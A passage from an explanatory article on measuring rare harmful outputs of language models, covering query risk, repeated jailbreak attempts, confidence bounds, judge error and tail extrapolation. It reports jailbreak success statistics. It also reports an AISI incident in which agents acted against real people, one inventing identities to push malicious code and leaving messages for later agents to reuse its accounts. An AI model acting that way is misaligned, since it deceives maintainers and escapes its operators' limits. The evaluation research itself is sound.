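Small changes in wording shifted the estimated query risk by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk was about one in eight million on a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated risk was 28% for the riskiest paraphrase, which asked for the leading method of encouraging xenophobic stances.

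The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high. To guard against this, Angell and colleagues drew 100 new answers per prompt from the tested models for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of these requests in the original wording and 61% in the riskiest paraphrase. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. So most of the effect is real, and a low query risk for one wording is weak evidence about the underlying request.

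### The worst of many unseen prompts

After release, users will send prompts that nobody tested. Let $F(t)$ be the share of prompts whose query risk is $t$ or less. If $n$ new prompts are independent draws from the same source, all of them have a risk of at most $t$ with probability $F(t)^n$, so

$$P(\text{worst of } n \text{ prompts has a risk above } t) = 1 - F(t)^n .$$

If one prompt in 1,000 has a query risk above 10%, there is a 95% chance that 3,000 new prompts include at least one such prompt. In the earlier example, no prompt has a risk above 1% for the evenly risky model, however many people use it. For the other model, there is a 63% chance that the first 100 prompts include at least one that always causes a failure.

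Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 paraphrases. They estimated $F$ from a random 30% and accurately predicted the worst query risks among the other 70%. But the test was fairly easy, because each request had 25 versions divided at random and almost every request had versions in both groups. The prompts in the larger group were therefore new in wording but not in subject. The method also can't predict a risk higher than any in the evaluation set, because the estimated $F$ equals 1 beyond that point.

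Jones and colleagues address that last problem by extrapolating. They convert each query risk into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log q) ,$$

which rises with the risk. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ should fall roughly along a straight line, $b - a\psi$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting the share equal to $1/n$ then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of $n$ prompts:

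$$\psi_n = \frac{b + \log n}{a} .$$

When the highest query risk is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a query risk of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, or to two-thirds of its size. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$ for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000. If no prompt in the test had a risk above one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be more than a hundred times the highest risk observed.

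Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the highest query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the risks.

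The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test.

Most of these experiments also used a stand-in for query risk, such as the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers per prompt took too much compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. When an evaluator has the model's weights, importance sampling could estimate query risk directly with less compute. Neither paper deals with prompts that change after release, and attackers will change theirs as soon as they learn what works.

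### Attackers who try again

An attacker who gets a refusal can repeat the request, perhaps with small changes. The relevant measure is then $S_k$, the share of requests that succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. Measuring it directly for large $k$ takes many queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting $S_k$ from a smaller test.

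They assume that query risks follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is then approximately

$$1 - S_N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha} ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a risk close to zero, so they hold out for a long time. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ makes success grow quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.) With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, for instance, the failure rate is again 1%, and 22% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts and 37% within 1,000.

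In practice they estimate $\alpha$ from $n$ attempts per request and scale up from the share that had survived by then:

$$1 - S_N \approx (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha} .$$

If 30% of requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 12% should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, calculating that share from each request's observed success rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its error is larger because it assigns zero risk to any request that never succeeded in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never succeed.

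The ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts, so comparing them on single attempts can lead a defender to prioritise the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the letters of a request was at first less successful than a trained attack model but overtook it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

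SABER's errors were small, but in nine of the twelve combinations it underestimated attack success, by up to six points, which made the model look safer than it was. The choice of judge made a larger difference than the extrapolation did. For the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B, success within 1,000 attempts was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other. A Beta distribution also cannot represent requests that never succeed, so if a model refuses some requests every time, predictions for very large numbers of attempts will be too high.

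### A whole deployment

It might seem that the spread of query risk must matter even more across millions of users. For some questions it doesn't matter at all. Jones and colleagues define *aggregate risk* as the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts gets one answer:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - q_i) .$$

If $n$ prompts are drawn independently, the chance of at least one failure, averaged over possible sets of prompts, is $1 - (1-\bar{q})^n$, where $\bar{q}$ is the failure rate. The formula depends on nothing else about the distribution of query risk. The evenly risky model and the model with 1% bad prompts therefore both have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 different prompts. They also have the same expected number of failures, $n\bar{q}$.

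The spread matters again when many users send the same prompt. If a prompt circulates online and 1,000 people try it, the evenly risky model will fail about ten times. The other model will fail every time or, far more probably, not at all.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses repeated testing to project failures in deployment. It collects up to 100 answers to each of 90 prompts and multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries. Under its broadest definition of failure, Gemma would fail about 19,500 times in 100,000 queries and GPT-OSS about 7,800 times. The ratio between them ranges from 2.5 to 11.4, depending on whether non-refusals and gibberish count as failures. These projections assume that answers are independent and that real traffic resembles the 90 prompts.

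The study contrasts those failure rates with scores of 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS, based on three answers per prompt, and concludes that shallow testing hides the difference. This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the scores deduct only half a point for a failure to refuse, while the failure rates count it in full. On the scores' scale, Gemma's 100 answers per prompt would average about 0.88, which is still below 0.978 by about six standard errors. Asking the same prompts more often makes an average more precise but doesn't change its expected value, so something other than the number of answers probably differed between the two tests.

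Repetition did lower the share of prompts with no observed failure for all four models in the study, as the formula for $S_k$ predicts. Query risk also depends on a model's settings. In the study, GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at temperature zero, the least random setting, and about 3% at 0.8. An evaluator should therefore test a model with the settings users will have.

### Runs, actions and incidents

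An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task, and there are several ways to count what goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to count such failures after agents in one of its own tests misbehaved on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

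The failure rate is 8.2% if a failure is a run with at least one such action. Counting actions gives 0.16 per run, which isn't a probability and could exceed 1. Counting incidents gives a much smaller number, because AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Dividing by the number of steps would make the rate smaller still, and an agent could lower it by taking more harmless steps.

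The total of 122 runs also combines very different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall 8.2% does not describe any of them. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Ten runs with failures are therefore weaker evidence than ten unconnected failures of how often a new agent would start such behaviour, and the usual error bars would be too narrow.

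The run is still the best basic unit for a test like this one, because an operator decides whether to start a run and its length doesn't dilute the result. The evaluator can score each run by the severity of its worst action and apply any of the earlier measures to those scores. Connected runs should count as one group. The resulting rate would apply only to similar conditions, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

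### Matching the level to the decision

For a company whose users mostly ask different things in good faith, the failure rate over realistic prompts is the right starting point, because it determines the expected number of failures. With a fixed number of answers, the best way to measure that rate is to ask as many different prompts as possible once each, because repeating prompts can't make up for having too few.

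That test is a poor way to judge whether a model can withstand determined misuse. For that purpose, the evaluator should report the share of requests that succeed within $k$ attempts, where $k$ is the number of attempts an attacker could make before the provider blocked the account. $k$ should be much larger for a model that anyone can run at home than for a service that bans people after five suspicious requests.

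Developers who want to know what to repair need the query risks themselves, grouped by request so that 24 safe wordings don't hide one dangerous one. They could summarise these risks with the ES over prompts, which is the average query risk of, say, the worst 5% of prompts. This would pick out a model with a few very bad prompts even if its overall failure rate were low.

Some harms would be unacceptable even once. For these, the decision depends on the chance of at least one failure over the whole deployment. Keeping that chance below 1% over a billion independent queries requires an average risk of about one in 100 billion per query. Importance sampling can produce estimates that small, but no one can yet confirm them by sampling answers, so a developer would need other safeguards, such as filters that check each answer before the user sees it.

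## How much testing does a claim about rare failures need?

So far, the failure rates of models A, B and C have been known. A real evaluator has to estimate them from a sample of answers, and a sample of ordinary size often contains very few serious failures, or none. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of failures in the sample, and much less on the number of harmless answers.

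### A test with no failures

Suppose a model fails on each answer with probability $p$, independently of the other answers. The chance that $n$ answers contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator who has seen $n$ clean answers can look for the failure rate at which that result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

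The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests of the size that AI developers use. If a model answers all 520 prompts in the attack benchmark AdvBench without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 answers. With 12,000 prompts and no failures, the bound would be 0.025%. A claim that a model fails less than once in a million answers needs about 3 million answers with no failures.

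The 95% confidence in these bounds means that if the true failure rate were above 0.57%, we would see 520 answers in a row without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

To reliably pass a test that allows no failures, a model needs a true failure rate well below the claimed rate. If its true rate is one in a million, 3 million answers will contain at least one failure 95% of the time. Even at one in ten million, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure. An evaluator who wants to allow for one failure needs to plan for about 4.7 million answers.

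### Intervals for a handful of failures

When a test does find failures, the same reasoning gives a range. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934. For $x$ failures in $n$ answers, the ends of their 95% interval are the rates $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ that satisfy

$$P(x \text{ or more failures} \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(x \text{ or fewer failures} \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025 .$$

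Any rate outside the interval would make the observed count surprisingly high or low. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about $3.7/n$, because the interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For 520 answers with no failures, the upper end is 0.71%, compared with 0.57% from the rule of three, so a reported bound has to be labelled as one-sided or two-sided.

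Kaur calculates the interval for a published result. Anthropic reported in the Claude 2 model card that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The usual normal approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.03% to 2.4%. Both ends are too low, and the error at the upper end is the one that matters for a safety test.

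The approximation gets worse as failures get rarer. Its interval has zero width when a test finds no failures, so in repeated 100-answer tests of a model like A, with a true failure rate of 2%, only about 87% of nominal 95% intervals would contain that rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, only about 10% would contain it, because most tests would find no failures.

Bowyer and colleagues checked the usual intervals on simulated evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so most of their simulated models were far from the rare-failure range, where coverage falls further below 95%. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one.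 They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide, but for an upper bound on harm, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. When there are no failures, the choice of method hardly matters. On 520 clean answers, the Bayesian method with a uniform prior also gives a one-sided bound of 0.57%.

AILuminate's top grade allows 12 violations in 12,000 answers, a rate of 0.1%. For a model with exactly 12 violations, however, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.16%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% would require six or fewer violations in the same number of answers.

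### Precision comes from the failures

For a rare failure, the standard error of the failure rate divided by the rate itself is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{expected number of failures}}} .$$

Twenty failures therefore give a relative error of about 22%, whether they came from 1,000 answers or from 20 million. Model C's 80 failures give about 11%. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, or about 100 million answers if the failure rate is one in a million.

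Mean shortfall has the same problem plus an additional one, because failures differ in severity. If $m$ is the number of failures and $v$ is the standard deviation of their severity divided by its mean, the relative error of mean shortfall is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{1+v^2} .$$

All of Model A's failures are equally severe, so $v$ is zero and the relative error is again 22%. If 19 of the 20 failures instead had a severity of 0.05 and one had 0.50, the relative error of the mean shortfall would be about 38%, and that of the order-2 lower partial moment about 84%.

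Expected shortfall (ES) looks safer because the evaluator fixes the size of the tail. ES at a tail level of 5% on 901 prompts averages about 45 answers, and at 1% it averages nine. Small errors in value at risk (VaR) barely change the estimate, because VaR minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Most of the standard error comes from the average excess over VaR:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{ES}_\alpha) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\max(0,\ L-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha))}{n}} .$$

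For Model A with 1,000 answers and a tail level of 5%, this comes to 0.071, twenty times the standard error of the mean loss. ES is 0.42, so the relative error is about 17%, compared with 3% for the mean. With 100 answers, the estimated ES is the average loss on the five worst answers, and it varies as follows.

| Failures among 100 answers from Model A | Chance | Estimated ES at 5% |
|---|---|---|
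| 0 | 13% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.74 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 0.90 |

The estimate is correct in about a quarter of tests, and in 40% of tests it makes Model A look safer than it is. At a tail level of 1%, the estimate of ES would be the loss of the single worst answer. The true value is 0.90, which no sample could exceed, and 13% of samples would give 0.10. Estimates of ES are therefore too low on average, and the bias is worst when the tail contains only a few answers.

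### Bootstrap intervals

Evaluators often use the *bootstrap* instead of formulas like these. A program draws $n$ answers from the $n$ observed ones, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the measure on the new set, repeats both steps thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for ES, lower partial moments and the difference between two models, without a separate formula for each.

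A bootstrap resamples only the answers observed in the test. If no answer failed, no resample will contain a failure, and the interval for the failure rate or mean shortfall has zero width. If exactly one of 520 answers failed, about 37% of resamples leave it out. The bootstrap interval for the failure rate then runs from zero to about 0.58%, while the exact interval goes up to 1.07%. No resample can contain an answer worse than the worst one observed, so an interval for ES at a small tail level does not account for worse answers that the test missed. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like the normal approximation, contained the true value too rarely in small samples, even with 10,000 resamples.

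A cruder limit avoids this weakness. Severity can't exceed the threshold $\tau$, so mean shortfall can't exceed $\tau$ times the failure rate. With 520 clean answers and a threshold of 0.5, the upper bound on mean shortfall is $0.5 \times 0.0057$, or about 0.003. For Model A's 20 failures in 1,000, the two-sided exact interval for the failure rate has an upper end of about 3.1%, which limits mean shortfall to about 0.015. That is almost twice the true value of 0.008, but the limit holds even if the worst failures never appeared in the test.

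### What a clean result is worth

An upper bound shows which failure rates a clean result leaves open. Kaur asks a further question, which is how far the result should change someone's mind. Suppose the failure rate is either an elevated value $p_u$ or half of that. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

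$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_u/2}\right)^n .$$

A test of 520 AdvBench prompts has a 59% chance of finding no failures if the failure rate is 0.1%, and a 77% chance if the rate is 0.05%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. After a clean result, somebody who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. A clean AdvBench run is therefore very weak evidence that a developer has halved a failure rate of one in a thousand.

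A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many clean answers to test for. Kaur gives these figures for reducing the odds that the failure rate is the elevated one rather than half of it.

| Elevated rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
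| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right column depends on how bad it is to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, and the two failure rates seemed equally likely before testing, the evidence has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100.

Kaur then assumes that no benchmark can have more than 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for hazards rarer than this, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The formula is sound, but the limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. Angell and colleagues collected more than three million answers per model, but these came from only 313 prompts, so they don't count as independent trials in this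 sense. Three million independent prompts would move the boundary to about one in two million.

A more sensitive scoring rule can also make a hazard practical to test. If the judge counts borderline answers as failures, failures become more common and a smaller test can estimate their rate. But the claim is then about borderline answers, and an evaluator would need separate evidence that a model that gives few of those also gives few catastrophic ones.

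### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur also compares a clean result with a result that contains exactly one failure. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and 520 prompts, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30. The single failure is the stronger evidence. The two are equally strong at a *crossing rate* of approximately

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n} ,$$

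which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above it, the clean result is stronger. At an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result divides the odds by about 14, and Kaur presents this as a reason not to dismiss benchmarks, since absence is informative when failures should have been common.

The comparison at 1% is less striking than it sounds. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 520 prompts would produce about five failures on average, so finding only one also favours the lower rate and divides the odds of the 1% rate by about 7. Zero failures and one failure are both evidence of safety, and zero is naturally the stronger evidence. Kaur points out that a single failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27% here. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only in the narrow range from 0.133% to 0.27%.

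These ratios concern how often a model fails, not whether it *can* produce a certain output at all. One confirmed example proves that it can, but no number of answers without that output could prove that it can't.

### Eight suites and their sizes

Kaur applies the arithmetic to eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model would complete all 313 StrongREJECT prompts without a failure 73% of the time, and all of AdvBench 59% of the time. Keeping the chance of a failure-free run below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. At a failure rate of 1%, it takes 299, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

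Comparing two models is harder. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, testing both with AdvBench gives a 23% chance of detecting the difference. The chance is 19% with HarmBench and 59% with the largest suite. Raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur's audit used the number of items in each suite and assumed failure rates, with no new tests of models. The results therefore describe test sizes, not the quality of the prompts. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

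The calculations also assume independent trials, and the paper is a preprint by a single author. Kaur gives the standard correction for related prompts, which divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (g-1)\rho ,$$

where $g$ is the average size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones.

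Even a large, independent test covers only the kinds of prompts it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from ordinary traffic and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. No large public collection of attacks exists, so it is still unknown whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

A skilled attacker may provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an expert testing campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9, about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts do in the 0.1% example. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful one divides the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and measuring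 real ones requires reference models that evaluators already know to be unsafe or acceptable. The whole campaign counts as one trial because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

### When the judge fails more often than the model

All of these calculations assume that the judge is right. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in 10,000, and the judge catches every one but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In a million answers there are 100 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms, so about ten of every eleven flags are false. In general, if the judge misses a share $m$ of harmful answers and flags a share $f$ of harmless ones,

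$$\text{observed failure rate} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f .$$

Here the observed rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. A larger test would measure the observed rate more precisely but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

An evaluator who knew $f$ could subtract it, but would have to know it very precisely. If the evaluator believed the false-alarm rate was 0.11% when it was really 0.10%, the corrected failure rate would be zero. Estimating $f$ to within 10% takes about 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 harmless answers with trustworthy labels. Having people read everything the judge flags is less work, since in this example it flags 1,100 answers out of a million.

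Having people check the flagged answers removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge missed 20 of the 100 harmful answers, they would be among roughly 999,000 unflagged ones, and a person who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 2% chance of finding one. A judge for rare failures should therefore err towards flagging too many answers, as long as people check the flags.

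Real judges are often much less accurate than the one in this example. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an openly available program that attacks a model automatically and reports a success rate for each kind of attack. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models and had two judges label the same roughly 23,000 answers. One judge was Garak's own set of detectors, which mostly look for fixed words and patterns, and the other was a language model. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 categories and on more than half in six. In one category, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they disagreed on 97%.

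To see which judge was better, Erez and colleagues compared both with a third, more elaborate language-model judge. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's detectors agreed with the third judge 72% of the time and the other language model did so 89% of the time, although the detectors did better in four of those categories. The researchers report that attack success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. That figure is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary error bar, because it is the share of answers on which two judges disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out in the success rate.

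The reference judge made mistakes too. On 200 answers that the paper's first author labelled by hand, it gave 10 false alarms and missed 4 successful attacks. That false alarm rate would be tolerable for attacks that succeed half the time, but if it held for a model with one real failure in 10,000 answers, there would be at least 500 false alarms for each real failure. The rate might well be lower on ordinary refusals, since several of the false alarms came from technical attacks where the judge counted partial results as complete.

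### Fitting a curve to the tail

If the worst outcomes are too rare to observe, an analyst can fit a curve to the bad outcomes that did occur and extend it. The usual method in extreme value theory takes every severity above a high cut-off and fits a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the excesses. With a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, the chance that an excess is larger than $y$ is

$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

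A positive shape means a heavy tail, a shape of zero means the tail shrinks exponentially, and a negative shape means severity has a maximum. The shape strongly affects extrapolation. With a scale of 1, an excess above 10 has a probability of 2.8% if the shape is 0.5 and 0.005% if it is zero.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the shape of the tail distinguishes models that have similar averages and similar tail averages. Four openly available models continued 30,000 prompts each, and a classifier called Detoxify rated the toxicity of the continuations. Zhou fixed five conditions, or gates, that two models had to meet before their shapes could be compared, then required the shapes to differ by more than 0.10 with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. No pair met all the requirements, so the claim that tail shape distinguishes such models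 failed under this protocol.

The first two gates require the models to have practically equal means and practically equal ES at a tail level of 10%. Zhou allowed a wider margin for ES because its estimates vary more from sample to sample. Zhou used these gates because a difference in shape would add little where the simpler measures already differ. They excluded five of the six pairs.

The third gate requires at least 500 answers above the cut-off. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, only 100 answers were above it, and adding noise to one model's input appeared to raise the shape by 0.28. The fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 answers above the cut-off, or about 31,000 prompts when the cut-off marks the worst 5%. Under the protocol's stricter rules, that many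 answers give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.15 or larger.

The fourth check, a goodness-of-fit test, revealed a different error. Detoxify's ratings are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, and very toxic answers pile up just below that limit. On the original scale, three of the four models failed the test, and all four appeared to have heavy tails, with shape parameters of about 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the ratings to a scale without limits, all four passed at the 99th percentile, and their shape parameters were between about −0.18 and zero. Safety scores between 0 and 1 have the same limit at the harmful end. A judge that uses only five levels makes the fit worse, because a smooth curve can't describe so few values.

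The fifth gate requires the shape to stay nearly the same when the cut-off moves slightly. At the 97th percentile, one pair of models passed every other gate, with a difference of 0.139. But the estimate for one of the two models changed too much at neighbouring cut-offs, so the apparent finding depended on which cut-off Zhou used.

At the 99th percentile, which Zhou used for the final verdict, the only comparable pair differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. That cut-off leaves about 300 of 30,000 answers, fewer than the third gate requires, so by the protocol's own rules the comparison should have stopped earlier. Zhou's results show how easily an analyst could have published a difference that wasn't there, though they don't show that tail shapes are the same. The results are also a good reason to distrust any catastrophe rate extrapolated from a few dozen bad answers.

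### Cheaper estimates and what they assume

Researchers claim that several recent methods can measure rare failures with far fewer answers than ordinary sampling needs. One is importance sampling, which draws harmful answers from a less safe model and reweights them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, applies the same reweighting to prompts. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes ten million ordinary samples.

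Kim and colleagues used school mathematics problems in which a program fills in the names and numbers. Failures clustered on particular values. In one template, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, involved the number 35, because the model kept getting $35 \times 43$ wrong. Their method draws some problems at random, records which values appear in the failures, draws those values more often in the next round, and repeats this ten times. It then reweights the results to correct for deliberately drawing too many difficult problems.

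On that template, random testing needed 156 times as many samples as the method to reach the same precision. Gains on the other templates ranged from none to about 17-fold. The large gain also depended on a majority vote, in which a problem counts as failed only if the most common of 16 answers is wrong. With four answers per vote, the gain on the same template was about 1.1-fold. Voting filters out accidental errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are easy to find. A safety evaluator usually can't filter that way, because one harmful answer out of 16 is a failure.

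The saving therefore depends on failures clustering on features the evaluator has listed in advance. Harmful requests have no obvious equivalent of the number 35, though an evaluator could build templates that vary the language, the cover story and the hazard. Kim and colleagues haven't tested safety safeguards, which they name as a direction for later work. The models they could compare most closely also failed on 0.025% to 0.061% of problems in the template concerned, well above the 0.001% that five nines allows.

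Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from a less safe version of the same model. They blend the next-word predictions of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a copy whose refusal mechanism has been removed, in varying proportions. As the blend approaches the original model, harmful compliance becomes rarer, and the logarithm of its rate falls roughly along a straight line. They measure the rate where it is high enough to observe, then extend the line to the original model. For example, if compliance is 10% at a blend of 60% original and 1% at 70%, the forecast for the original model is one in 100,000.

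They report that this takes up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, but for a narrower task than measuring a rate. They took harmful prompts on which the model never complied in 100 answers, and tested how well each method picked out those on which it would comply at least once in 100,000. A method can rank prompts well while getting every rate wrong by the same factor. They also observed the straight line in only one small model. If the line bends in the last stretch before the original model, where checking would take too many answers, the forecast will be wrong without any warning.

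*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed lower bound on a prompt's query risk. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, so the exact probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities of its words and fragments. The paper's program searches the tree of possible answers, using the model's internal activity to find the branches that look most harmful. When a partial answer is already harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total. The branches it counts don't overlap, so the total can't exceed the true query risk, even if the search is badly guided.

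In experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, ordinary sampling found no failures and gave a lower bound of zero on the probability of failure, while the new method nearly always gave a positive bound. The positive bounds ranged from about one in a million down to $10^{-34}$, which is practically zero. The sampling baseline was also very small, because the experiments limited each method to 1,000 words or word fragments, only about a dozen complete answers for one of the models.

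The guarantee assumes that a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows, and that the judge can detect one. In most of the experiments the judge was a short list of forbidden words, so a warning that mentioned one of them would count as harm. The method also needs access to the model's internals and covers only one prompt at a time. Most importantly, a lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a bound close to zero may only mean that the search missed the harmful branches. Nazeri and colleagues still rely on the Clopper–Pearson interval for an upper limit on the query risk, and after a dozen clean answers that limit is 26%.

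## Do tail measures change the comparison of real models?

Tail measures need more testing than averages, so it matters whether they ever change a decision. They do for the invented models A and B, which have the same mean loss but different expected shortfall (ES), the average loss over a model's worst 5% of answers. A's ES is nearly twice B's. A few papers report both averages and tail measures for real language models, and their tables show how often the two lead to different decisions.

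### Scoring four kinds of social harm

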